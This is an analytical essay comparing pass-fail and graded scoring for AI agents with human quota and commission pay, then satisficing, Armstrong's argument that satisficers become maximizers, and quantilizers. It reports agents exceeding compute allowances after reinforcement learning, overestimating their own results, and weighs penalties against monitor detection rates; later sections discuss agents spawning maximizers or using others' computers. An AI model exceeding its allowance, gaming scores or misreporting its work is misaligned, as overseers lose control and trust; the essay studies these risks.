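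The value of a resource also depends on whether the agent can use it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) compared two agents that search the web. The plain one stayed at 30.7% accuracy with every tool budget from 30 upwards, because it stopped using the extra calls. The other tracked its budget, and its accuracy rose from 29.8% with a budget of 3 to 37.4% with 200. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents write training data for other models, increasing the time limit from 45 minutes to 180 raised one agent's score from 0.184 to 0.541. The extra time let it test its drafts on the target model and adjust their difficulty, which it couldn't have judged by reasoning alone. *VeRO* (2026), in which one agent improves another, found both patterns with the same optimising model. Raising the budget from 2 to 32 lifted the score on a customer-service benchmark from 0.412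 to 0.528 but left the scores on two reasoning benchmarks flat.

Extra work can even make results worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to keep working until they used up a set budget. Many improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, partly because they lost correct answers they had found earlier. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks designed to show when longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

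These results are consistent with the general point that extra options can't lower the best result an agent could get, because that point applies only if the agent may ignore them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cites a related theorem by Good, that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, but says that extending the idea to money, energy or compute takes a lot of idealisation. Even an agent that is free to stop can end up with a worse result if it doesn't recognise its best work. On average, the agents in *OWE-Bench* submitted a version within 2 points of their best, but some kept working on the aircraft task past their best design and submitted a worse one.

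### Do agents pursue the gains open to them?

An agent whose behaviour followed a graded score exactly would keep working for as long as it had free time and more work could improve its score. Many current agents stop well before that. *AgentGA* (2026) gave single agents an allowance of 180 attempts on each of 16 data-science competitions. Fourteen of the 16 stopped before using 90% of it, after a median of 22.5 scored experiments. All 14 had mentioned the allowance while planning, so they hadn't forgotten it. In 11 of those 14 competitions, a system that kept starting new agents from earlier work found a better score on the development data, though at a much higher total cost.

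*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two runs that ended before spending half of their budget for model use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. These runs weaken the argument as a prediction about today's agents, though the weakness may be temporary. *AgentGA* conjectures, without testing it, that models stop early because their training rarely includes tasks with hundreds of experiments.

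Models differ widely in how much of their allotted time they use. In *OWE-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used almost all of every time limit. Claude Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75% of every limit, from minutes to many hours, so it can't have been stopping at the point where further work would no longer raise its score. Cole and colleagues also told Opus that it had eight hours for the aircraft task instead of four. Its score rose by 14.3 points, even though 38 of the 48 runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four. The stated limit therefore affected how much Opus attempted, separately from how much time it needed.

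Some evidence suggests that reaching the top score shortens an agent's work. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents wrote programs to play games, with no stated budget or deadline. Sessions that never reached the top score ran for a length typical of the model. Those that reached it ended sooner, after some further polishing. GPT-6 Astra never stopped after a failed final check; it always edited the program and tested again. This fits the idea that an agent works harder before reaching a target score than after, but the sessions that reached the top score also tended to be on easier games, so the score may not fully explain the difference.

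Agents can also misjudge the quality of their work. All fourteen models in *OWE-Bench* overestimated how well their work would do on hidden test cases, by 21 points on average. If an agent in the delivery example made the same error at a quality of 60, it would believe it was at 81, well above the pass mark. It would stop early and fail, even though more compute would have been very valuable.

Training can bring an agent's behaviour closer to what the score rewards. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, reinforcement learning on a graded reward made a small model exceed its allowance much more often. An agent that leaves half its budget unspent may therefore use more of it after further training on the same kind of task.

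### What taking more costs the agent

Using more resources usually doesn't lower an agent's score, as long as the agent stays within its allowance. An attempt by Claude Fable 5.2 at an *OWE-Bench* task costs $105 on average, but the score doesn't reflect this. A designer can include resource use in the reward, as *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) does by reducing the reward for success according to the resources the agent used to explore.

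Beyond the limit, the cost may be a penalty for breaking the rules. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* derives how large it has to be. Let $V_c^*$ be the highest reward that an agent can earn within the rules and $V_s^*$ the highest it can earn by breaking them. A penalty of $\lambda$ makes compliance the better choice only if

$$\lambda > V_s^* - V_c^*.$$

Suppose the delivery agent has an allowance of 8 units of compute and could take any amount more without paying for it. Under the pass mark, it already succeeds 97.7% of the time, so it can gain at most 0.023 by breaking the rules, and a penalty of 0.03 is enough to deter it. Under the graded score, each further doubling of its compute adds 0.10. Ten doublings, which take the agent to 8,192 units, cancel out a penalty of 1, and no fixed penalty is large enough to deter it if the supply of compute is unlimited.

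Whether a penalty deters cheating also depends on the chance of detection. If a monitor catches only one violation in ten, a penalty of 1 becomes an expected penalty of 0.1. That is still more than the agent with 8 units could gain by cheating under the pass mark, but under the graded score two extra doublings are worth 0.2. With an allowance of only 4 units, the pass-fail agent could gain up to 0.5 by cheating, so the same penalty would no longer deter it.

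## Threshold bonuses and linear pay in human work

Employers chose between these two kinds of scoring long before AI developers did. A firm can pay its salespeople a fixed bonus for reaching a quota or a share of everything they sell. Economists have decades of records on how people respond to each.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent. The employer can see results but usually can't see effort, and results depend partly on luck. Paying for results therefore encourages work but makes the worker's income uncertain. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe a tension between using pay to allocate risk and using it to reward productive work. Someone who sells coats on commission might lose half her income in a warm November, however hard she works. A fixed salary would remove that risk but give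 her no financial reason to sell.

Suppose an employer is considering two contracts for a salesperson who sells coats. The quota contract pays a $1,000 bonus if she sells at least 100 coats in the month. The linear contract pays $10 per coat. On the last day of the month, she can sell five coats by working hard or none by taking it easy, and she would rather take it easy unless hard work earns her at least $30.

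| Coats sold before the last day | Gain from working hard, quota contract | Gain from working hard, linear contract |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $0 | $50 |
| 97 | $1,000 | $50 |
| 110 | $0 | $50 |

Under the linear contract, she works hard in all three cases. Under the quota contract, she gives up at 60 coats, because the bonus is out of reach, and eases off at 110, because she already has it. At 97 coats, she has a much stronger reason to sell than the employer would want. She might talk a customer into a coat he will return next week, or offer a discount that costs the shop more than the sale is worth.

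### The case for a straight line

The best-known argument for linear pay is in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987). In their model, a worker sees her output so far and can adjust her effort throughout the pay period. If pay jumps or bends at some level of output, her incentive to work depends on her past luck. If pay is linear, each extra unit of output earns her the same amount, so she has no reason to change her effort after a good week or a bad one. Under the model's assumptions, linear pay is the best scheme for the employer.

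Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this partly to how much freedom the worker has. A worker who can influence the accounts in many ways can exploit a complicated pay formula. They add that a pay rule for such a setting has to work well in many different circumstances, and a complicated one won't.

The textbook version of the model also shows how steep the line should be. Let the worker's effort $e$ produce output worth $e$ on average, with random variation of variance $\sigma^2$. Effort costs her $\theta e^2/2$, and $r$ measures how much she dislikes risk. If she receives a share $b$ of the output, she does best to choose $e = b/\theta$, and the share that creates the most value for worker and employer together is

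$$b = \frac{1}{1 + r\theta\sigma^2}.$$

If $r\theta\sigma^2$ is 1, for example, she should receive half the value of each extra unit. If she doesn't mind risk, she should receive all of it, and the employer can take its profit as a fixed charge.

The result depends on assumptions, including that the worker's attitude to risk stays the same as she gets richer. In a preliminary draft, *Aggregation and Convexity in the Provision of Dynamic Incentives*, Hemmer (2017) assumes different preferences and finds that the best contract adds a curved component to linear pay, so that pay rises faster at higher output.

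Jensen (2003) argued that managers' pay should rise linearly with performance, regardless of their budget targets. When a manager's bonus depends on meeting a target, she gains by understating what she can achieve while her superiors are setting it, and by moving sales or costs between periods afterward.

Targets create a further problem, the ratchet effect, if the employer raises them after good results. A seller who could sell 130 coats this month may stop at 100 if she expects that selling 130 would raise next month's quota to 130. Linear pay avoids this only if the employer keeps the rate fixed, because a worker who expects a high income to lead to a lower rate per coat also has a reason to hold back.

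### Easing off and giving up

Artz, Böke and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets*, tested these predictions on 511 sales employees at a European clothing retailer, using daily sales from 2013 to 2018. The employees earned a salary, plus a bonus of about 10% of their total pay in any month they met their target. They met it 43% of the time. The company set all twelve monthly targets once a year, so a good month couldn't raise the next month's target.

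For each employee, Artz and colleagues estimated how much a little more selling would raise the chance of meeting the target. Employees sold more in the rest of the month when the estimated increase was large. This effect almost doubled between 30% and 60% of the way through the month, and doubled again by 90%. But fewer and fewer employees had targets still in doubt. The share of targets with between a 10% and a 90% chance of being met fell from 65% after 30% of the month to 23% after 90%.

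Employees worked harder after bad weather brought in customers and moved a nearly hopeless target within reach. Because employees cannot control the weather, this finding helps to rule out the explanation that those near their target are simply better sellers.

Navy recruiters behaved similarly under a more complicated plan of piece rates, quotas, prizes and standards. Asch (1990), in *Do Incentives Matter?*, followed recruiters from April to August 1986. Most enlisted more people as they neared the date when they could qualify for a prize. Those with high past output, who were already likely to win, enlisted fewer. Recruiters also enlisted markedly fewer people immediately after winning. In a companion report based on data from Chicago, *Navy Recruiter Productivity and the Freeman Plan* (1990), Asch concluded that the recruiters' behaviour fitted the plan's incentives but perhaps not the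 Navy's goals. She suggested shortening the time between deadlines and giving a larger point bonus for high-quality recruits.

Quality can suffer even when people keep working. Arkes and Cunha (2014), in *Workplace goals and output quality*, used records of all Navy recruits from fiscal years 1998 to 2010, when recruiters had monthly goals for the number of people they signed up. Recruit quality fell significantly towards the end of the month.

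Shorter periods have drawbacks too. *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* describes a field experiment in which daily quotas kept weak salespeople from giving up in the last days of the month, because each day offered a new chance. But the strongest salespeople gave up more often early in the month than they had before, and sales shifted away from expensive, high-margin products, which reduced the firm's profits.

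### Moving results from one period to another

A worker who has met this month's quota can gain more by delaying a sale than by easing off. If she asks a customer to wait until the first of next month, the sale counts towards the next quota.

Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, looked for this behaviour among executives. He collected the bonus plans of 94 large American industrial companies, which covered 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980. The typical plan set aside a share of the company's earnings above a floor, and 30 of the companies also had a ceiling. The bonus pool was

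$$B = p \times \min\left(U,\ \max(E - L,\ 0)\right)$$

where $E$ is reported earnings, $L$ is the floor, $U$ is the largest excess over the floor that counts, and $p$ is the share. In 1980, for example, Gulf Oil could set aside 6% of its earnings above 6% of its capital, up to a tenth of its dividends.

Accounting rules leave managers some choice about when to report a profit. Suppose a manager's bonus starts when annual profit reaches $100 million and stops growing at $150 million, and she can move $10 million of profit between this year and next. If profit is heading for $80 million, she can't reach the floor, so she does best to defer $10 million to next year. At $120 million, she does best to bring $10 million forward, since a bonus now is worth more than an uncertain one later. At $170 million, the last $20 million earns her nothing, so she again does best to defer $10 million.

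Healy measured accruals, the difference between the earnings a company reports and its cash flow. Accruals from changes in inventory raised reported earnings in 80% of the years between the floor and the ceiling, but in only 59% of the years below the floor and 69% of those above the ceiling. He also compared companies that had passed their ceiling with companies that had similar cash flows but no ceiling. Average accruals were lower for the first group in nine out of ten comparisons.

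Healy's evidence about the floor is weaker. He counted a year as below the floor if reported earnings were below it, but low accruals reduce reported earnings and could themselves have put a year in that group. He acknowledged that this biased the test. Changes in accounting methods, such as a new way of calculating depreciation, didn't follow the predicted pattern. According to *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, two 1995 studies cast further doubt on his results. Holthausen and colleagues could replicate only some of them, and Gaver and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with managers smoothing earnings instead of making a bad year look worse.

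Oyer, in *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, looked for the same behaviour in manufacturers' sales. Companies end their financial years at different times, so he could separate the effect of the financial year from seasonal demand. Sales were higher at the end of a company's financial year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle. In many industries average prices also fell towards the end of the year, but not by enough to explain the whole rise in sales. Steenburgh points out that this pattern is consistent with somebody in the company responding to the pay plan, but that one can't tell from company totals whether it is the salespeople or the executives.

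Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied records of individual deals at a leading seller of business software. Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, reports that the data covered almost 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, at an average price of about $350,000. The company paid a commission whose rate rose with a salesperson's total sales, and no lump-sum bonus.

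Timing matters under such a plan. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% on everything above that. A salesperson who closes four $1 million deals earns $200,000 if she closes one in each quarter, but $500,000 if she closes them all in the same quarter. She can therefore give a customer a large discount for signing at the right time and still earn more, especially since most of the discount comes out of the employer's revenue.

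Larkin found that prices were significantly lower in quarters when a salesperson had a financial reason to close the deal, and that this cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue. A reader of Kwak's post, who had 25 years in the industry, objected that managers under pressure to meet quarterly totals cause most of the discounting. That pressure could explain lower prices at the end of every quarter, but it doesn't easily explain why prices depended on what an individual salesperson stood to gain.

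Sales managers who are close to a personal quota gain by keeping weak salespeople on the team and lowering those salespeople's quotas. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) used records from 244 firms to estimate that this motive explained 13% to 15% of the quota changes and retentions among poor performers. This is the closest case in this literature to acquiring resources to reach a threshold, since the manager keeps staff whom the firm might prefer to replace.

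### A company that changed from quotas to commissions

Kishore, Rao and colleagues persuaded a pharmaceutical company in an emerging economy to change its pay plan in October 2008. *Bonuses Versus Commissions* (2013) uses monthly data from 458 sales territories for the 18 months before and after the change. Under the old plan, salespeople received a lump sum worth about 2.5% of a quarterly quota if their territory reached it. The new plan paid 8.33% of all sales above a quota 30% lower than the old one. Salespeople whose territory sold exactly the old quota earned the same under both plans, because 8.33% of the sales between the two quotas is also 2.5% of the old quota.

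They estimate that the commission raised sales per person by about 24%, with the largest gains in the least productive territories. This estimate may well be too high. All the territories switched to the commission at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and the national drug market was already growing at double-digit rates. The unadjusted average rose by only 10%.

The change in timing is harder to attribute to a growing market. Under the bonus plan, sales in territories that had already met their quota with a month to go were about a third lower than expected in that last month, then about a third higher than expected the month after. Territories with almost no chance of meeting their quota showed a similar but smaller pattern. Under the commission plan, sales in territories that had passed their quota early were about a third higher in the last month and didn't fall afterwards.

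Salespeople with quotas don't always play timing games. Kishore and colleagues note that Steenburgh found none among sellers of office equipment. They suggest that large orders, which involve bank credit and long negotiations, are harder to move between months than small deliveries to pharmacies.

### Work that the employer can't measure

Despite these problems, quotas remain common. Kishore and colleagues cite a 1998 survey in which 95% of the Fortune 500 companies that responded used a quota in their sales pay. Bonham (2019) notes in *Recognition Rules and Compensation* that executive bonuses still tend to have floors and caps.

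Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 paper on jobs with several tasks offers one reason to avoid strong linear pay. Suppose a worker divides her effort between output, which the employer can measure, and care of the equipment, which it can't. She puts $t_1$ hours into the first and $t_2$ into the second, and the cost to her depends only on the total, $t_1 + t_2$. If an extra hour earns her $a_1$ on output and $a_2$ on care, she will spend time on both only if

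$$a_1 = a_2.$$

Since the employer can't measure care, $a_2$ is zero. Any positive $a_1$ then leads the worker to put all her effort into output and let the machine wear out. If the machine is valuable enough, and she is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without extra pay, the employer may do best to pay a fixed salary.

Real workers don't respond this completely, since many take pride in their work or worry about being fired. But strong incentives can lead people to break rules as well as neglect tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own performance rating.

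The pharmaceutical salespeople had two tasks of this kind. Visits to pharmacies led to orders that counted immediately towards their pay. Visits to doctors built demand for the company's drugs over time but had no measurable effect on current sales. When the company moved to commissions, average daily visits to doctors fell from 10.1 to 7.9, while visits to pharmacies rose from 4.9 to 6.7.

The plans differed most after salespeople had met their quota. Their visits to doctors then rose from 8.0 to 13.0 a day under the bonus plan and fell from 8.5 to 6.9 under the commission plan. The lack of incentive that made the bonus plan worse for sales also left people free to do something else the company valued. Before salespeople met their quota, they visited doctors about equally often under both plans, so the bonus did little to protect this unmeasured task while there was still money to earn.

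### When people stop under linear pay

Linear pay never gives a worker a reason to say that she has earned enough. Kishore and colleagues' model shows what stops her instead. A worker with ability $\psi$ produces $\psi e$ from effort $e$, which costs her $\theta e^2/2$. Under a commission at rate $a$, her best effort is

$$e = \frac{a\psi}{\theta}.$$

Under a bonus for reaching a quota $Q$, a worker with ability $\psi$ chooses effort $Q/\psi$ if the bonus is worth the effort, and otherwise the minimum the employer will accept. Suppose her ability is 2, the commission rate is 0.12, the quota is 50 and the effort-cost parameter $\theta$ is 0.01. She produces 48 units under the commission and 50 under the bonus. If $\theta$ falls to 0.001, she still produces 50 under the bonus, but 480 under the commission. Only the rising cost of effort limits her output under the commission, so if $\theta$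 were zero there would be no limit.

People might also stop working because they have set themselves a target. New York taxi drivers are a well-known test case because a driver who leases a cab keeps the fares, and the last trip of a shift pays as well as the first. Camerer and colleagues (1997) found that drivers worked shorter hours on days when they earned more per hour, which suggested that many aimed for a certain income each day and went home when they reached it.

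Later evidence mostly contradicts the finding by Camerer and colleagues that taxi drivers work longer on days when they earn less per hour. Researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing income by hours, so mistakes in the records can create this pattern. If a record of an eight-hour shift wrongly shows ten hours, the day looks both longer and worse paid. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this. Farber (2005) looked at individual decisions to stop and found that hours already worked predicted them better than income already earned. Farber (2015) used electronic records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013 and found that most drivers worked more when they could earn more. Only a small minority behaved as though they had a strict income target. This evidence suggests that tiredness and the value of free time affect when drivers stop more than income targets do.

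Targets can still matter to people beyond the money attached to them. Kuhn and Yu (2025), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied small retail sales teams whose pay plan included a lump-sum bonus and several points at which the commission rate went up. Many teams finished the day right at the level that earned the bonus, as standard theory predicts. But teams also finished unusually often at the points where the rate rose. Standard theory predicts that they would rarely stop there, because the next sale pays more than the last one. The teams may have treated these points as goals in their own right.

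### What carries over to AI agents

The incentives in the coat seller's table don't depend on human psychology, so they apply equally to an AI agent with a pass-fail score. But a trained model may not respond to them as the clothing retailer's employees did, because the employees knew how their bonus worked and could check their progress every day.

An agent can play timing games only if it can move something from one scoring period to another, which it can't do when it fixes software bugs in separate training episodes. But an agent that runs a business for a year against quarterly profit targets could shift profit between quarters, as Healy's managers had the chance to do. The ratchet effect could also appear if an agent knows that a good result today will raise the standard for its later work, provided that its total reward depends on both.

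People are a worse guide to AI agents under linear pay than under threshold bonuses. A salesperson on commission gets tired, wants time with her family, and may lose her job or go to prison if she commits fraud. All of this limits what she does to earn more, even though her pay plan sets no limit. A software agent doesn't tire, has no free time to protect and can't go to prison, and its score often leaves out the cost of computing power. In Kishore and colleagues' model, such an agent has a $\theta$ close to zero, so it still has a point at which to stop under a bonus but not under a commission. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer has a reason to make pay less steep because workers dislike risk, but training an agent for the highest expected reward removes that dislike.

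None of these studies measured whether people on commission take more resources without permission than people on a quota. The workers mostly varied their effort, the timing of their sales or their prices, often in ways their employers had authorized. The studies are therefore better evidence about how effort responds to a threshold than about theft or unauthorized access.

The multitask result applies to AI agents more directly. When an agent's score depends only on the speed of a program and nobody checks how the agent achieved it, keeping to an allowance of computing power is like caring for the equipment. It adds nothing to the score and may make the program slower. A bounded task removes that conflict once the agent has reached the top score. The pharmaceutical salespeople used their slack to visit doctors, but they had a job description and managers who checked on their visits. Once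 an AI agent has a perfect score, the score gives it no reason to do anything useful with its remaining time.

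## Satisficing and other ways of wanting only enough

A salesperson on commission can stop after selling 100 coats if she has decided that 100 is enough. She would earn more by continuing, but she isn't trying to earn as much as possible. If an AI agent chose its actions in a similar way, it might stop early even under an open-ended score.

### Simon's aspiration level

The economist Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, doubted that people choose the way economic theory assumed. The theory required them to value and rank every possible outcome, and Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complicated. He proposed that people set an "aspiration level", examine their options one at a time and take the first that meets it. The following year he used the word "satisfice" for this behaviour.

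Simon's main example is a man selling a house who has decided that $15,000 is acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both acceptable, and theLARGER is better, but Simon pointed out that offers often arrive one by one, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. Simon thought chess players also look for a good move rather than the best one. He tried this on two middle-game positions. The next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could go in about $10^{24}$ legal ways, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them for each position.

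Let $a_1, a_2, \dots$ be the options in the order the agent examines them, $v(a)$ the expected payoff of an option and $\alpha$ the aspiration level. The agent chooses option $a_k$, where

$$k = \min\{\, i : v(a_i) \geq \alpha \,\}.$$

Suppose an agent has to speed up a program. The grader scores its work from 0 to 100, and the agent's aspiration level is 70. It can think of five plans, which it examines in the order below. A plan that doesn't work breaks the program and scores 0.

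| Plan | Chance of working | Score if it works | Expected score | Hours of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 69 | 69 | 2 |
| B | 80% | 90 | 72 | 4 |
| C | 90% | 90 | 81 | 10 |
| D | 98% | 75 | 73.5 | 60 |
| E | 95% | 100 | 95 | 400 |

The satisficer rejects A, accepts B and stops without looking at the rest. It uses 4 hours of computing, while a maximizer chooses E and uses 400.

Simon's own rule for uncertain outcomes is stricter, because it requires every possible outcome of an option to be satisfactory. None of the five plans meets this rule at an aspiration level of 70. Simon expected the aspiration level to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find, and lowering it to 69 would make plan A acceptable.

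He also expected the level to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find. In an AI agent, this could undo most of the benefit, because more computing power makes good plans easier to find. Each success would raise the level, and the agent would never have enough. A designer who wants the agent to stop should therefore keep the level constant or only let it fall.

Simon noted that an organism that fails to meet its standards can widen its search as well as lower them, and that more persistent organisms rely more on widening the search. A persistent agent that can't reach the level it is aiming for might widen its search to include plans for getting more computing power, in which case satisficing gives no protection against resource acquisition.

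### Rules that look like satisficing

An agent can seem to want only enough while in fact maximizing something. For example, it might maximize a capped utility, which counts the score only up to 70:

$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\min(U, 70)]$$

Plan A is worth 69 by this measure, B 56, C 63, D 68.6 and E 66.5. The agent chooses A, which is certain to miss the target, because losing one point for sure is better than a 2% chance of losing 70.

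Another agent might maximize its chance of reaching the target:

$$\max_a \; P(U \geq 70)$$

It chooses D, which has a 98% chance, and uses 60 hours. To this agent, plan A is worthless.

These are the choices that capped and pass-fail scores reward. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for a score of 70 or more and 0 otherwise, an agent gains by using 56 more hours than plan B needs, because the extra hours raise its chance of success from 80% to 98%. A pass mark doesn't reward satisficing itself, though a model trained on one might still learn to satisfice.

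An agent might also aim for the highest score it can get after paying for the search. Say that examining a plan costs 2 points, and that before it looks, the agent thinks a plan's expected score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the best plan so far has an expected score of $y$, one more look will improve on it by an average of

$$\int_y^{100} \frac{x - y}{100}\, dx = \frac{(100 - y)^2}{200}.$$

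This equals the 2-point cost when $y$ is 80, so the agent takes plan C, the first worth at least 80.

The agent behaves just like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 80, but its level depends on how many points are deducted for each look. If the deduction is 0.02 points, the agent looks for a plan that scores at least 98. It examines all five plans, finds none that good and returns to E. A satisficer with a fixed level of 70 still takes B. This difference matters because computing tends to get cheaper, which would lower the deduction and raise the agent's level but leave the satisficer's unchanged.

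Simon worked out a version of this rule for the house seller. The best price to hold out for on any day is the price the seller can expect if he refuses that day's offers and chooses well afterwards. But to calculate that price, the seller would need almost complete information about future offers. Simon's central argument was that people usually lack such information, so he didn't think of satisficing as maximization with search costs included.

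| Rule | What the agent chooses | Plan | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | Highest expected score | E | 400 |
| Satisficing | First plan with an expected score of at least 70 | B | 4 |
| Capped utility | Highest expected score, counted only up to 70 | A | 2 |
| Chance of reaching the target | Highest chance of scoring at least 70 | D | 60 |
| Counting search costs | First plan with an expected score of at least 80 | C | 10 |

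The satisficer does well here partly because of the order of the plans. If it had thought of E first, it would have accepted E and used 400 hours.

### A million paperclips

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives a larger version of his paperclip example, in which an agent has to make exactly one million paperclips. If the agent maximizes expected utility, it will try to make the probability that the number is right as high as possible. Like the agent with 32 paperclips, it therefore has a reason to keep checking in case it has miscounted.

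Suppose the first count leaves a 1% chance of error and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises the agent's expected utility by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. If each recount also lowers the agent's utility by 0.0001, it stops after two. If there is no such penalty, it never stops, and it might build better counting machines once ordinary recounts have become almost useless. Capping the utility doesn't help, because the utility already can't go above 1.

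A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success can stop after the first count, when its chance is 99%. But building a thousand counting machines also meets that threshold, so the satisficer could just as well do that. It needs a further rule for choosing among acceptable plans.

Simon's rule of taking the first good enough option works if the agent thinks of modest plans first. He admitted he had no theory to predict the order in which a person examines alternatives, and an AI agent's order might be quite unlike a person's.

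The agent could instead take the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. In the five-plan example, it would then choose B regardless of the order in which it considered the plans, though it would have to examine all of them to be sure. However, this rule makes the agent a maximizer again, this time of resources saved, and its choice depends on which resources it counts. If it counts only its own computing hours, a sixth plan that runs the 400-hour job on another team's computers would appear to use the fewest resources.

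A third option is to make the resource limit part of what counts as acceptable. Simon allowed for choices with several standards, such as comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness. The agent could require an expected score of at least 70 and no more than 8 hours of computing. Only B meets both requirements, whatever order the agent considers the options in. The hours still have to include any that the agent takes from others, but the agent no longer gains anything by using as few as possible.

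### Can a satisficer turn into a maximizer?

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that we should expect a satisficer that can rewrite itself to be as dangerous as a maximizer. The satisficer in his argument is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. The argument starts from the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent maximizes } U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{the same agent satisfices } U].$$

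This holds because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer. So if a satisficer has a complicated strategy that would reach its level, it can also turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the strategy. This may be simpler if the satisficer can easily rewrite itself.

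In the five-plan example, "become a maximizer" would be another plan on the list, leading to plan E and an expected score of 95. The satisficer accepts it if it comes up before B. Despite the title, the argument shows only that a satisficer has no objection to becoming a maximizer, not that it prefers to become one.

Several readers replied that an agent that already expects to reach its level has no reason to become a maximizer. Armstrong answered that becoming one would get the agent to that level, while staying as it is might not.

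One commenter made up a game show in which a satisficer has a reason to become a maximizer. The satisficer's level is an expected 9 paperclips. It tosses a coin, and if it loses, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it refuses those, it gets 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects only 8.5, which is below its level. A maximizer would refuse the 9 to get 10, so it expects 9. The satisficer can reach its level only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

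Another commenter pointed out that an agent which chooses its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong took this as support for his view, since such an agent would already be behaving like a maximizer. But the agent has to behave like a maximizer only when nothing less will reach its level. When several strategies are good enough, it can still choose among them by whatever rule it has.

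Other replies change the definition of a satisficer. If the agent's utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, 10 paperclips are worth no more to it than 9. The game is then worth 8.5 either way, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. Armstrong agreed, but said that this agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function.

Under Armstrong's definition, the agent would be content with a 1 in $10^{100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, since the expected number is 10. Capping the utility makes that gamble almost worthless, but the agent would again recount its paperclips endlessly.

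A satisficer could also leave its own code alone and build a separate maximizer to do the work. One commenter noted that the maximizer might keep working after the satisficer was satisfied. This plan seems closer to what current agents could do, since a coding agent can easily start a script that tries new settings until somebody stops it. Armstrong thought it would be very tricky to write a rule against creating maximizers. How often a satisficer would choose such a plan depends on what else is acceptable to it, a question researchers have tried to settle with theorems on power-seeking.

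### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the "quantilizer", an agent that picks at random from the better actions a trusted person might take. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, describes it as a formal version of satisficing. The quantilizer starts from a distribution $\gamma$ over actions, which might give the probability that a person takes each one. It sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution and draws one action from that part. With $q = 1$ it imitates people, and as $q$ gets smaller it comes closer to always taking the best action a person might take.

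Suppose programmers with the same task would choose plan A 50% of the time, B 30%, C 15%, D 4% and E 1%. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer keeps the top tenth of this distribution by expected score, which consists of all of E's 1% and 9 of C's 15 percentage points. It therefore chooses E 10% of the time and C 90%.

The limit on harm follows from the way the quantilizer draws its action. An action in the top fraction has at most its original probability divided by $q$, and every other action has probability zero. So the probability $Q(a)$ that the quantilizer takes action $a$ satisfies

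$$Q(a) \leq \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be any cost of the action that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all the actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

With $q = 0.1$, the expected cost is at most ten times what it would be if a person did the work, even for costs the designer never thought of. The programmers use 10.1 hours of computing on average, so the quantilizer can't average more than 101 hours. It averages 49, while the maximizer uses 400.

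The bound also applies to unauthorized acquisition. If one in 1,000 of the programmers' plans involves using someone else's computer without permission, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in 100 attempts. If none of their plans involves this, the quantilizer never does it. MIRI gives a similar answer to the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer. Building one may be a good way to satisfice, but a quantilizer will avoid it if people would hardly ever do it.

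Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a higher expected utility under the same limit on how much likelier any action can become, as Carey (2019) explains in *When to use quantilization*. But the agent's safety still depends on the distribution. If a disaster has a one in 1,000 chance under the distribution, a tenfold limit lets that chance rise to one in 100, which may be far too high.

Quantilizers also do badly when they make many decisions in a row. An agent that draws each of 20 steps separately with $q = 0.1$ could make a particular sequence of steps up to $10^{20}$ times likelier than it is in human work. The total harm may still stay within ten times the human level if it is just the sum of harms from single steps, but the limit is useless if harm comes from a combination of steps that each look harmless. The agent could instead draw a whole plan at once, but then the designer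 needs a trusted distribution over whole plans.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested the idea on three simple control tasks and games whose scores only roughly matched what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned, so an agent that maximized the score leaned over and fell. Carey trained quantilizers on the highest-scoring human demonstrations and compared them with agents that imitated all the demonstrations.

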